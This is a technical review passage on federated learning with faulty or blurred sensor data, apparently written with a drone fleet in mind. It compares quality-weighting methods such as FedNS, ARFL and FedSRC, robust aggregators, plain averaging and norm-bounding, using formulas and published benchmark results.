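A robust aggregator that rejects the update from a drone with a defocused camera also loses the information from that drone's images. Researchers who treat sensor faults as a data-quality problem consider this wasteful, because a blurred photograph still records a real scene and usually has the right label. They would give the drone's update less weight, or change how the drone trains so that the blur matters less.

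Blur removes fine detail and leaves coarse detail almost untouched. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels multiplies the contrast of a pattern that repeats every $P$ pixels by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/P^2}.$$

After a Gaussian blur with $\sigma = 2$ pixels, a pattern that repeats every 40 pixels keeps 95% of its contrast, while one that repeats every 4 pixels keeps less than 1%. A model can still learn the outline of a harbour from the blurred pictures, but not the markings on a deck.

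### Why a small weight can beat none

Statistics offers a more general argument for keeping poor data. Suppose the server is estimating one parameter. The mean from the clean devices is right on average but has a random error with variance $v$. The mean from the faulty devices has variance $u$ and is also off by a constant amount $b$, the bias that blur introduces. If the random errors are independent and the server gives the faulty group a share $s$ of the total weight, the expected squared error is

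$$(1-s)^2\,v + s^2\,(u+b^2), \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad s^* = \frac{v}{v+u+b^2}.$$

The best share is never zero, because the clean devices' mean always has some random error that the faulty devices can help average out.

In an invented example, a fleet has five clean drones and fifteen blurred ones, and each drone's update has a variance of 5, so $v = 1$ and $u = 1/3$. If $b^2 = 8/3$, the best share for the blurred group is a quarter, which gives an error of 0.75. Excluding the group gives 1.00, and weighting all twenty drones equally gives 1.75. A fleet with hundreds of clean drones would lose almost nothing by exclusion, since $v$ would be tiny.

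### Sorting devices by their gradients

The server first has to find out which devices have poor data. Li, Funk and colleagues (2024), in *Collaboratively Learning Federated Models from Noisy Decentralized Data*, proposed a method called FedNS that does this in a single round:

1. Each device trains as usual and records the size, or norm, of the gradient for each batch of images.
2. It reports these norms to the server along with its update.
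3. The server splits the devices into two groups with K-means, a standard clustering method. It labels the group with the larger norms "clean" and the other "noisy".
4. From then on, it multiplies the usual weight of each clean device by one factor, $\alpha$, and that of each noisy device by a smaller one, $\beta$.

One might expect poor images to produce larger gradients, since the model makes more mistakes on them. A plausible reason for the opposite result lies in the network's last layer, the only one FedNS measures. For a single image, let $h$ be the features that the earlier layers extract, $p$ the predicted class probabilities and $y$ the correct answer. The absolute values in the last layer's gradient then add up to

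$$\lVert p-y\rVert_1\,\lVert h\rVert_1 .$$

Early in training, the model's predictions are close to random for every image, so the first factor varies little. Blurred or washed-out images probably produce weaker features, which makes the second factor smaller. The order might reverse for a fault that adds false detail, such as static, although FedNS also raised accuracy when the faulty devices had a mix of many distortions.

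The main experiments simulated 20 devices and distorted every image on 15 of them. For each image, the software picked defocus blur, Gaussian blur or reduced contrast at random and applied it at high severity. Li, Funk and colleagues chose these three distortions because they did the most damage. The table gives the accuracy in per cent when data was spread evenly across the devices. FedNova is a variant of federated averaging that corrects for devices taking different numbers of training steps.

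| Dataset | FedAvg, no faults | FedAvg, 15 faulty | Trimmed mean, 15 faulty | FedAvg with FedNS | FedNova with FedNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.14 | 78.62 | 78.92 | 81.67 | 88.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.79 | 44.58 | 41.81 | 48.14 | 59.19 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 94.72 | 67.39 | 68.30 | 78.22 | 93.31 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 53.26 | 24.32 | 16.97 | 27.85 | 48.50 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 92.34 | 88.14 | 90.09 | 89.61 | 90.57 |

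Faulty devices reduced the accuracy of plain averaging by 27 percentage points on the satellite images, the closest of these datasets to a drone's view. Accuracy fell by only four points on clothing, perhaps because a model can recognise a shirt by its outline. FedNS combined with FedNova recovered most of the loss on the satellite images.

The gain from FedNS alone is harder to isolate. When devices hold equal amounts of data and take equal numbers of steps, FedNova should reduce to federated averaging. Yet with FedNS the two differ by seven points on CIFAR-10 and fifteen on EuroSAT, so some implementation detail probably affects the results too.

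The trimmed mean barely improved on plain averaging for CIFAR-10 and did worse on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. This was a harsh test, since three-quarters of the devices were faulty and the trimmed mean's guarantee holds only when most devices are sound. Still, the result shows what a fleet-wide fault such as a dust storm could do. The trimmed mean also works in combination with FedNS, reaching 82.63% on CIFAR-10 and 29.43% on Tiny-ImageNet, slightly better than plain averaging with FedNS.

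Accuracy fell much more when a faulty device had no good images left. With FedNova and severe distortion, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.02% when half of each faulty device's images were distorted, 88.90% when four-fifths were, and 81.45% when all were. On CIFAR-100, the same three levels gave 62.70%, 60.96% and 49.48%. Li, Funk and colleagues did not test levels below one half because they considered the effect negligible. A drone whose lens fogs up halfway through a survey may therefore do little harm compared with one whose camera was never in focus.

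### What exclusion costs

Li, Funk and colleagues also varied the noisy group's weight while keeping the clean group's factor at 2.0. They used FedNova on CIFAR-10, again with 15 faulty devices.

| Factor for noisy devices | Accuracy, evenly spread data (%) | Accuracy, uneven data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (excluded) | 82.82 | 75.31 |
| 0.1 | 87.17 | 82.49 |
| 0.3 | 88.65 | 88.34 |
| 0.5 | 87.53 | 84.05 |
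| 0.7 | 86.28 | 83.44 |
| 1.0 | 84.33 | 81.27 |
| No FedNS (all devices equal) | 81.45 | 82.16 |

Accuracy rises and then falls as the weight grows, as the formula for the best share predicts. At the best setting, each noisy device counts 15% as much as a clean one, and the noisy group has 31% of the total weight. Even at a setting of 1.0, which Li, Funk and colleagues call direct aggregation, a noisy device has only half the weight of a clean one.

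Excluding the faulty devices leaves the model with images from only five devices, about 12,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. This was still slightly better than treating all devices equally when the data was evenly spread, but with uneven data it was by far the worst choice, seven points below equal treatment, probably because faulty devices held most of the images in some classes. Excluding a drone with salt on its lens could likewise remove a fleet's only photographs of a stretch of coast.

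Part of the harm from excluding noisy devices may come from the weighting formula, because the weights as printed don't add up to one. They total 0.5 when the factor for noisy devices is 0, 0.725 when it is 0.3, and 1.25 when it is 1.0. Unless the software rescales the weights, the runs also differ in how far the model moves each round.

FedNS has two further limitations in practice. Its K-means step always produces two groups, so in a fleet with no faults it would still mark some working devices as noisy. In tests with suitable batch sizes, the server sorted all 20 devices correctly, but it sorts each device only once, when the device first takes part, so it would miss a lens that went out of focus in round 50.

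### Weighting by loss

Other methods update the weights throughout training. In *Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning with Corrupted Data Sources* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022), each device reports its loss, the shared model's error on the device's own training data. The method, ARFL, chooses the model $w$ and the device weights $a_k$ together by minimising

$$\sum_k a_k L_k(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k \frac{a_k^2}{n_k}, \qquad a_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k a_k = 1,$$

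where $L_k$ is the loss of device $k$ and $n_k$ its number of training examples. The left-hand sum favours devices with low losses, and the right-hand sum penalises concentrating the weight on a few of them. A very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary federated averaging, while a $\lambda$ close to zero gives all the weight to the device with the lowest loss.

For a fixed model, the solution accepts the $p$ devices with the lowest losses. If $N_p$ is their combined number of examples and $\bar L_p$ their average loss, each accepted device gets

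$$a_k = \frac{n_k}{N_p}\left[1+\frac{N_p(\bar L_p - L_k)}{\lambda}\right],$$

and a device whose loss is too high gets zero. Suppose ten drones hold equal amounts of data and $\lambda$ equals the total number of examples. Seven have a loss of 0.4, two over rare terrain have 0.8, and one with shuffled labels has 2.3. ARFL gives the seven a weight of 0.12 each, the two 0.08 each and the last drone nothing. The drones over rare terrain lose influence, but the model still learns from them.

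In tests with 100 devices on CIFAR-10, shuffling the labels on half the devices reduced federated averaging's accuracy from 73.6% to 47.0%, while ARFL reached 69.7%. But the researchers set $\lambda$ ten thousand times higher for clean data than for corrupted data, using knowledge about the fleet that an operator may not have.

Heavy random pixel noise on half the devices did no harm, and federated averaging still scored 73.6%. In the FedNS experiments, by contrast, blur and low contrast lowered the score by 11.5 points. More of the devices were faulty there, but the type of damage probably matters too. Random noise differs from image to image, so it mostly adds variance, which averaging reduces, whereas blur adds bias because it removes the same kind of detail every time.

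Loss also seems to be a reasonable indicator of poor data outside these benchmarks. In the dental X-ray experiments in *Impact of Labeling Inaccuracy and Image Noise on Tooth Segmentation* (2025), devices whose data had added noise or wrong labels had consistently higher training losses and learned more slowly than the others. Federated training still outperformed training on pooled data or on each device alone.

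A device can also use its loss to decide whether to train at all, which saves battery and radio time. *Empowering Clients* (Talukder, Rana and colleagues, 2025) presents FedSRC, a system in which each device tests the shared model on its own data and skips the round if the loss exceeds a limit. The server sets the limit from the median and spread of the previous round's losses, and each device adjusts it for how unevenly its data cover the classes. With 30% of devices corrupted, FedSRC reached 78.0% accuracy on a set of handwritten characters, compared with 74.9% for plain averaging. When more devices were corrupted, it reduced computation by up to 55% and communication by up to 30%.

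FedSRC excludes devices, so it risks losing data from rare terrain. Talukder and colleagues found that devices with very unusual data and devices with bad data had similar losses at first. The losses of the bad devices separated from the rest as training went on, which suggests that a server should wait before judging an unusual device. FedSRC can also readmit excluded devices from time to time. Talukder and colleagues say its adjustment for uneven data makes it easier for devices with such data to take part, but the formula as printed lowers the maximum loss allowed for these devices, which makes it harder.

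### Letting the other devices judge

A device's loss on its own data can be high simply because its terrain is difficult. Stripelis, Abram and Ambite (2022), in *Performance Weighting for Robust Federated Learning Against Corrupted Sources*, instead had the other devices test each model. Every device sets aside 5% of its images, the server sends each new model to all the other devices, and they return counts of right and wrong answers for each class. If the combined accuracy on class $c$ is $r_c$ and there are $C$ classes, the model's weight is proportional to the geometric mean

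$$\left(\prod_{c=1}^{C} r_c\right)^{1/C}.$$

A geometric mean of per-class accuracies drops sharply if accuracy is very low on even one class. Accuracies of 0.76, 0.84 and 0 have an ordinary mean of 0.53 but a geometric mean of 0.09, after the method replaces the zero with 0.001 to keep the result above zero.

In one test on CIFAR-10, some devices labelled every aeroplane as a bird. When the three devices with the most data did this, training on all devices with performance weighting produced a better model than training on only the uncorrupted ones. Excluding a device that mislabels aeroplanes also discards its correctly labelled cars, ships and frogs. The test used false labels rather than poor images, but a camera with a dead patch in one corner would raise the same choice between weighting and exclusion.

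With ten devices, the method needs 90 extra model transfers per round, which is a lot for drones on a weak radio link. Stripelis and colleagues also tested it only on devices with the same mix of classes. A drone that has never seen one of the classes could get a very low score even though its images are good.

### Training that withstands distortion

Giving a device's contributions less weight limits the damage from its poor images but doesn't help the device learn from them. In *Robust Asymmetric Heterogeneous Federated Learning with Corrupted Clients*, Fang, Ye and Du (2025) changed the local training as well. Their system, RAHFL, is for devices that run different networks, as a mixed fleet of small and large drones might. The server can't average networks with different structures, so the devices compare their predictions on a shared set of unlabelled images.

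For local training, RAHFL makes altered copies of each image $x$:

$$x' = \eta x + (1-\eta)\sum_{i=1}^{3} m_i\,S_i(x).$$

Each $S_i$ applies one to three random alterations, such as rotation, and $\eta$ and the $m_i$ are random mixing proportions. The alterations differ from the distortions already in the data so that the network doesn't only learn to undo one type of damage. A penalty then encourages the network to make similar predictions for the original image and two altered copies. The training also uses contrastive learning, which makes the internal features of images from the same class more similar.

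When the devices exchange predictions, each one learns only from devices that are at least as accurate as itself. A device with a bad camera can therefore learn from a better one without passing on its own mistakes.

Fang and colleagues tested four devices, each with a different network and 10,000 images. When every training image on every device could be randomly distorted, devices that trained alone averaged 61.4% on clean test images. Ordinary two-way sharing lowered this to 60.7%, one-way sharing raised it to 77.7%, and the distortion-resistant training brought it to 80.1%. With clean training data, the full system scored 84.4%.

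No device in the distorted case had a reliably clean dataset, yet the fleet came within about four points of its result with clean data. This is strong evidence that distorted images are worth keeping in a situation where guarantees that rely on a sound majority do not apply. However, most of the improvement came from choosing which devices to learn from rather than from the new local training. The local training helped more when devices trained on clean images had to recognise distorted ones, where the altered copies and the penalty raised accuracy from 65.9% to 75.8%.

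There are also reasons to be cautious about the benefit of one-way sharing. The server ranked the devices using labelled images from the test set, which real fleets may not have. Even the device that did best alone improved from 67.0% to 80.4%, although it began with no better device to learn from. The ranking can change during training, but selective learning does not fully explain a gain that large. The system also needs a public set of images and more computation on each device, which would burden a palm-sized drone.

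### Simulated damage and real faults

RAHFL's distorted images came from CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with 15 types of digital distortion, including noise, blur, weather effects and compression, each at five levels of severity. Researchers can therefore test every method on the same distorted images and compare the results with those from clean versions.

FedNS and RAHFL pick a distortion at random for each image, whereas a real fault such as a scratched lens marks every image in the same place. The variety of random distortions may help a network generalise, but a network trained behind a single scratched lens may learn to rely on the scratch. In the dental experiments, adding simulated noise improved all three ways of training, which makes those results hard to apply to a worn sensor.

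Korobeinikov, Chuprov and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning Robustness on Real World Data in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, came closer to a physical fault by sending images of traffic signs over a network that dropped packets at random. Live video often uses a protocol that does not resend lost packets, so the gaps remain in the picture. Losing 2% of the data cut the score of a stop-sign detector trained on clean images from 84 to 41. Digital noise, greyscale and higher contrast all raised the score above 92, so a test that used only noise would have missed the danger.

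Korobeinikov and colleagues then trained a federated model on a mixture of intact and damaged images. It handled data loss much better than the centrally trained detectors, but the network and training data also differed, so the improvement may not be due to federation itself. Plain averaging on the mixture did best in most cases, ahead of the geometric median, a robust aggregator that picks the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

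More recent work covers a wider range of sensor problems, still largely through simulation. *Mitigating Resolution-Drift in Federated Learning* (2025) deals with cameras of different resolutions, which can make the shared model fit some resolutions and fail on others. The cameras work correctly, but the effect on training resembles that of a blurred lens. *Federated learning framework for collaborative remaining useful life prognostics* (2025) adds noise to readings from aircraft-engine sensors.

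Karbalayghareh, Love and Brinton (2026), in *Distributed Edge Learning under Imperfect Data Sensing*, worked out how sensor noise affects training in theory. Their bound depends on

$$\kappa = \operatorname{tr}(G\Sigma),$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how much noise the sensor adds to each feature and $G$ how strongly each feature affects the gradient. If there are two features with sensitivities of 4 and 0.1, a sensor with noise variances of 1 and 3 scores 4.3. One with variances of 3 and 1 scores 12.1, although the total noise is the same. A quality score based only on how noisy the images look could therefore rank these two sensors as equal.

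For a sensor with constant settings, the noise term in the bound is proportional to $\kappa/D$, where $D$ is the number of samples the device has collected, so collecting more data reduces it. That result assumes the noise averages to zero in the gradient. A drifting calibration or a defocused lens causes a systematic error, which more data from the same sensor would not remove.

### When a device lies about its data

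The main objection to quality weighting is that the information about quality often comes from the device itself. In FedNS, a malicious device can report a large gradient norm and join the clean group. Suppose one of the fifteen devices in the noisy group does this. With factors of 2.0 and 0.3, its share of the total weight becomes

$$\frac{2.0}{6 \times 2.0 + 14 \times 0.3} = 12.3\%,$$

compared with 5% under plain averaging. The defence would more than double the attacker's influence.

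ARFL has the same weakness, as Li, Ngai and colleagues acknowledge. If the drone with shuffled labels in the earlier example reports a loss of 0 instead of 2.3, its weight rises from 0 to 0.144, the highest in the fleet, while the drones over rare terrain fall to 0.064. Performance weighting prevents a device from scoring itself, but the devices that score it can also report false results.

Supporters of quality weighting can reply that this attack works only if the attacker controls the message the device sends. If the attacker can only poison the data, the device still reports the norm or loss that the data actually produce. Talukder and colleagues assume attackers of this kind, while Li, Funk and colleagues leave attacks out of scope. But an attacker limited to the data could try to choose images that earn a good score, such as sharp photographs with a few false labels.

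Two methods weight devices without relying on a self-reported quality score. *Selective Collaboration for Robust Federated Learning* (Tupitsa, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) calculates the weights from the devices' gradients, according to how relevant each device's data are to a chosen objective. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026) builds adjustable weights into a method designed to withstand malicious devices. An attacker would then have to forge a convincing update, which is harder than reporting a false number.

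## The case for ordinary averaging

Defenders of ordinary averaging argue that many fleets need neither robust aggregation nor quality weighting. They say most corruption shifts the mean only slightly, so a defence can lose more accuracy than it preserves. Avent and colleagues suggested that federated averaging might already tolerate mild noise, and later researchers tested the idea.

### Weeds and wildlife in New Zealand

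In *Keep It Simple*, Huang, Sohail and colleagues (2023) ran plain federated averaging on two collections of field images from New Zealand. They chose small groups of devices, where one bad device should do the most damage. The images were real, but they simulated the faults.

The first task was to guide a pasture robot that sprays weeds. Its near-infrared camera records 148 values per pixel, and the model must distinguish ragwort, gorse and blackberry from grass. Three sites acted as the devices. Site A had about 60,000 samples, site B had 30,000, and site C had only 6,000, with a single weed species. Models trained on one site's data alone reached at best 70% accuracy for site A, 60% for B and 40% for C. The federated model reached 94% after 2,000 rounds and 96% after 10,000, close to the 99% of a model trained on all the data in one place.

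A robot in a large pasture may lose its connection or stop transmitting to save its battery. Huang and colleagues therefore made one site at a time skip rounds at random. Accuracy barely changed when site A took part in three-quarters of the rounds, and fell by less than 15% when it took part in a quarter. For the two smaller sites, the drop stayed below 5%.

They also tested failures in one direction only. When a site trained but could not upload its model, accuracy fell by less than 4%. Failing to download the new shared model did more harm, probably because the site keeps training an old model and then uploads the result, which pulls the mean back toward that older model. A missed upload only removes one contribution.

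Dropouts are a mild test because the server mostly receives too little information rather than false information. The second task used false labels. Camera traps around Wellington photograph animals in bursts of three, and volunteers or ecologists label the pictures. Huang and colleagues scored the model by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a given kind of animal, AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random picture containing it higher than a random picture without it. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

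With 15 correctly labelled devices, the AUROC was about 0.90. It fell to 0.86 when seven of the 15 had wrong labels. Removing those seven and training on the other eight gave 0.88. A perfect detector of bad devices would therefore have recovered only half the loss. The other half came from having correctly labelled pictures from eight devices instead of 15.

These differences are small and the figures are approximate. Huang and colleagues don't say how many of the seven devices' labels were wrong, and they didn't test a robust aggregator for comparison. They still recommend federated averaging for rural networks with unreliable connections and non-technical users.

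### How small steps protect the mean

Huang and colleagues attribute the tolerance for wrong labels to a low learning rate. They set this rate, $\eta$, which controls the size of each training step, to 0.0001. They also used Adam, a training method that rescales gradients so that one step usually changes a parameter by no more than about $\eta$, however wrong the label. After $m$ steps, a device has moved any parameter by at most about $m\eta$, and averaging over $n$ equally weighted devices reduces its effect to at most about $m\eta/n$.

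If each of six devices takes 100 steps per round, one bad device can move a parameter by 0.01 in its own copy and by 0.0017 in the shared model. The other five can offset that change in the same round.

This protection fails if the step size itself is wrong. In a separate test with six correctly labelled devices, the researchers raised the learning rate on one. With that rate at 0.004 or below, the final AUROC stayed around 0.88. Above 0.004, the shared model's AUROC never exceeded 0.5, so one device's wrong setting made the model useless for all six.

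In the example with 100 steps, a device with a rate of 0.004 can shift the shared model by 0.067 per round, while the other five together can shift it back by only 0.008. By this calculation, a single device could outweigh the rest at a rate of 0.0005. The real threshold was eight times higher, perhaps because a device that overshoots tends to move back and forth instead of in one direction.

Wrong labels also do more harm when the device that has them uses too high a learning rate. With five normal devices and one with wrong labels, the AUROC was 0.88 when all six used the normal learning rate and 0.85 when the device with wrong labels used ten times that rate.

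A mistyped learning rate is an accident, but it affects the whole message a device sends, because the device no longer runs the prescribed training program. The mean withstood seven corrupted devices out of 15 when only their labels were wrong, but failed with one out of six when the training was wrong. For the mean, how much of the message a fault affected mattered far more than the number of corrupted devices.

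### A theorem in favour of the mean

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, proved that the mean can be the better choice when corruption stops at the labels. Let $f$ be the average loss of the honest devices, $f_k$ the loss of device $k$, and $\delta$ the share of devices that are corrupted. The proof rests mainly on two limits, which must hold for every model $w$:

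- Heterogeneity: no honest device's gradient is further than $\xi$ from the honest average, so $\lVert \nabla f_k(w) - \nabla f(w)\rVert \le \xi$.
- Bounded effect of wrong labels: no corrupted device's gradient is further than $A$ from the honest average, so $\lVert \nabla \tilde f_k(w) - \nabla f(w)\rVert \le A$, where $\tilde f_k$ is the loss on the false labels.

The remaining assumptions, all standard, are that the loss has a minimum value, its gradient changes smoothly, and random sampling of images adds limited noise.

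The error of the mean then follows in one line. If $\tilde g$ is the average gradient of the corrupted devices, the mean of all the gradients is

$$(1-\delta)\nabla f + \delta \tilde g = \nabla f + \delta(\tilde g - \nabla f),$$

which differs from the honest average by at most $\delta A$.

Peng and colleagues use a definition of robustness close to the $(f,\kappa)$ one. They call an aggregator $\rho$-robust if its output is never further from the honest mean than $\rho$ times the distance from that mean to the furthest honest update. Its error is therefore at most $\rho\xi$.

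The effect on training is easiest to see in the earlier conference version by Peng, Li and Ling, which leaves out sampling noise. After $T$ rounds with step size $\gamma$, the gradient at the chosen model $\hat w$ satisfies

$$\lVert \nabla f(\hat w)\rVert^2 \le \frac{8\,(f(w_0)-f^*)}{\gamma T} + \begin{cases} 10\,\delta^2A^2 & \text{for the mean,}\\ 10\,\rho^2\xi^2 & \text{for a } \rho\text{-robust aggregator,}\end{cases}$$

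where $w_0$ is the starting model and $f^*$ a floor under the loss. A gradient of zero would mean that training had settled. The first term shrinks as training continues, while the last term remains however long the fleet trains.

The choice of aggregator then depends on how $\delta A$ compares with $\rho\xi$. When fewer than a third of the devices are corrupted, no aggregator can have a $\rho$ below $\delta/(1-2\delta)$. If one device in ten is corrupted, this minimum is 0.125, so the mean has the smaller bound whenever $A$ is less than $1.25\,\xi$. Known aggregators have larger proven values of $\rho$. For the trimmed mean in the same fleet, the proven value is 1.125, so plain averaging has the better guarantee until $A$ exceeds $11.25\,\xi$. These are worst-case guarantees, and the trimmed mean may do better in practice.

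Wrong labels cannot make $A$ arbitrarily large, at least in softmax regression, a simple one-layer classifier. The gradient is the input (the pixel values $a$) multiplied by the prediction error, the same form as in the last layer that FedNS measures. A wrong label changes the error, but the gradient's length cannot exceed $2\lVert a\rVert$.

Honest devices can differ by about as much. If each holds pictures of a single class, $\xi$ is of the same order as $A$. For example, a drone that has photographed only harbours and a drone that labels every field "harbour" both push the model strongly towards predicting "harbour".

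In that case the mean is order-optimal, meaning no other rule can improve on its guarantee by more than a constant factor. Peng and colleagues proved that any method that cannot tell which devices are corrupted must have a squared error of at least order $\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)$ for some fleet. When $A$ is no larger than $\xi$, the mean's guarantee of $\delta^2A^2$ matches this lower bound. Ignoring constants, the corresponding guarantee is larger by a factor of $1/(1-2\delta)^2$ for the trimmed mean and $1/\delta$ for centred clipping.

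An order-optimal error can still be large. The theorem applies to the mean even when most devices are corrupted, but a model trained mostly on false labels will be useless no matter which rule combines the updates.

### Ten devices, one with wrong labels

Peng and colleagues tested the theorem with ten devices, one of them corrupted. The corrupted device changed each digit label $b$ to $9-b$ with a set probability. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. FABA repeatedly discards the update furthest from the average. LFighter, a defence designed for flipped labels, sorts the gradients into clusters and discards the smaller, denser one.

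| Dirichlet parameter | Labels flipped | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (fairly even) | none | 94.41 | 93.85 | 94.10 | 94.20 | 94.29 |
| 5 | all | 94.15 | 93.82 | 94.23 | 94.37 | 93.71 |
| 0.1 | none | 94.07 | 92.51 | 94.04 | 91.70 | 91.34 |
| 0.1 | all | 83.27 | 83.05 | 94.26 | 94.49 | 80.54 |
| 0.01 (very uneven) | none | 94.56 | 91.64 | 86.78 | 86.81 | 80.08 |
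| 0.01 | all | 85.05 | 82.78 | 77.31 | 81.62 | 72.58 |

The mean had the highest accuracy in 21 of the 36 combinations tested, and it beat the trimmed mean in all 36. The clearest evidence for ordinary averaging comes from the tests where nobody changed a label. In those tests, the trimmed mean's protection against attacks lowered accuracy by more than 14 percentage points on very uneven data.

The mean also did much worse than other methods in some settings. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and every label flipped, the mean fell by eleven points, while FABA and LFighter prevented almost all of the damage. An operator who knew that the data were moderately uneven and the corruption severe would have chosen one of those two.

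The mean also did best on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 in a more extreme split, where each device held a single class. The measured values of $\xi$ and $A$ were close together, as the theory requires. No method matched the accuracy of a fleet without corruption, which would have been hard to do because the corrupted device held the only pictures of its class. The mean still generally came first when two or three of the ten devices were corrupted.

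Yang, Shi and Li (2025) proved in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* that the more corrupted devices an aggregator can tolerate, the larger its worst-case error when none are present. For example, suppose that of ten honest drones, seven send 1 and three send 5, so the correct mean is 2.2. A trimmed mean that cuts one value from each end returns 2.0, while cutting two from each end returns 1.67 and cutting three returns 1.

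### From wrong labels to blurred pictures

Peng and colleagues assume that the corrupted device's images are clean and only its labels are wrong. A blurred lens corrupts the images but leaves the labels correct, and the argument partly carries over to that case. The bound for the mean depends on $A$ and on the sampling noise, and the algebra is the same whether a label or an image caused the deviation.

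In softmax regression, the size of the input sets the limit on $A$. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, so it can't increase that size, apart from small effects at the edges. A dead pixel reduces it, and a hot pixel can only rise to the top of the sensor's range. The limit therefore holds for all three faults. It would not hold for a software bug that fed in pixel values from 0 to 255 where the model expected 0 to 1, because the inputs, and therefore the limit, would be 255 times larger.

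Deep networks have no such simple limit, because their gradients also depend on the weights in every layer. Peng and colleagues found that $A$ was bounded in small networks, but they measured it only for flipped labels.

For a fleet with blurred cameras, the case for the mean depends on how $A$ compares with $\xi$. If blur changes a drone's update less than moving the drone from harbours to farmland would, the theorem supports using the mean. The FedNS experiments were close to the opposite case, because the data were evenly spread, which made $\xi$ small, and three-quarters of the devices were faulty. In those experiments, blur and low contrast lowered federated averaging's performance on satellite images by 27 points.

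FedNS recovered much of that loss. This does not contradict the theorem, because the lower bound applies to the worst possible fleet, and a method can do much better when faulty updates have a recognisable feature, such as unusually small gradients.

### A billion phones and very few attackers

An earlier argument for the mean concerned phones. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google argued that researchers were testing defences against implausibly large attacks. Studies commonly assumed that an attacker controlled 20% to 50% of the devices. Google's phone keyboard had about a billion installations, so even 25% would mean 250 million phones.

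They estimated that an attacker could realistically poison the data on at most 0.1% of devices and take full control of at most 0.01%, because full control requires breaking into each phone's operating system. Both estimates came from earlier surveys and discussions among experts, not from a count of hijacked phones. They also argued that an attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each or rent a large botnet, avoid detection, and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app, and that anyone with those resources could make more money from bank fraud.

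With shares this small, plain averaging usually lost little accuracy (in per cent):

| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data on 0.1% of devices | Crafted updates from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The FEMNIST figures are uncertain because, elsewhere in the same work, Shejwalkar and colleagues report losses of about five points for poisoned data and two for crafted updates.

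The mean does well here because the server selects only a few devices per round. If it picks 50 and one device in 10,000 is malicious, a malicious device takes part in about one round in 200. However, the simulated attackers multiplied their updates by as much as $10^{20}$, and Shejwalkar and colleagues note that selecting just one such device stops all further learning.

The scores hide some of this damage because they record the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training. A model that an attacker destroyed in round 300 still got credit for its accuracy in round 299. Over 500 rounds, the low end of the range Avent and colleagues give for phones, the chance of selecting at least one malicious device is about 92%. An operator would need to notice the collapse, restore a saved model and exclude that device.

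The estimate is a poor guide for drones. One drone in a fleet of ten is 10%, a thousand times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed for hijacked devices, and it probably takes part in every round. They considered federations of up to 100 members that all take part, such as banks and hospitals, but dismissed crafted updates there because these institutions have contracts and professionally maintained software. A drone is more exposed, because it can come down in a field where anyone can pick it up. The cost of an attack, $25 per device, also does not limit accidental corruption, such as that caused by a dust storm.

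Peng and colleagues later criticised the 0.1% limit as restrictive and showed that averaging can tolerate wrong labels on 10% to 30% of devices when data are very uneven. This extends the case for averaging to small fleets, but only where the problem is corrupted data. It doesn't test the 0.01% assumption, which concerns devices that can send anything.

The same 2021 work also compared how much accuracy is lost with each defence. With 1,000 devices and uneven CIFAR-10 data, plain averaging and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6%, Multi-Krum 86.2%, the median 84.2% and Krum 46.9%. The trimmed mean lost no accuracy here but lost 14 points in the most uneven MNIST split, so an operator can't assume that a defence will always reduce accuracy by the same amount. Computation can also be an obstacle, because Krum and Multi-Krum compare every pair of updates. For 5,000 phones, that means about 12.5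 million comparisons of entire models per round.

### Capping the size of an update

The main objection to averaging is that a single faulty machine can skew the average arbitrarily, which *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) describes as well known. The drone that sends $10v-9$ can do this because nothing limits the size of its message. Small local steps and limited pixel values do not prevent it, because a flipped bit or an attacker can change the update after training.

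Defenders of averaging can reply that the server should cap the size of each update. One way to do this is norm-bounding, in which the server treats each update as a change to the current model, shortens any longer than a threshold $\tau$, and takes the mean. This is centred clipping with the reference point at zero.

With a cap on the length of each update, the assumption of a bounded effect holds for any message. If every honest update is shorter than the cap $\tau$, a corrupted update differs from the honest mean by at most $2\tau$ after capping, so the capped mean is off by at most $2\delta\tau$. A cap would also have limited the effect of the camera trap with the wrong learning rate, although Huang and colleagues didn't try one.

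In the fleet where seven drones send 1, two over rare terrain send 5 and one corrupted drone sends −50, the ideal result is 1.89 and the plain mean is −3.30. Capping the size of each contribution at 5 before averaging gives 1.20. A cap of 2 gives 0.90 because it also shrinks the contributions from rare terrain. If the corrupted drone sends −1 instead, a cap of 5 has no effect and the mean is 1.60, which is closer to the ideal than most robust aggregators came.

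Norm-bounding did about as well as more elaborate rules in the experiments on phones, and it takes little more computation than a mean. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that with up to 1% of devices compromised, attacks reduced accuracy by less than one point in most settings, whether the server used norm-bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. Steady attack from 0.1% of devices over 5,000 rounds reduced accuracy by less than 5% under norm-bounding and did not affect Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. Limiting how much data each device may train on helped against poisoned data, since the poisoning attack relied on very large numbers of false examples.

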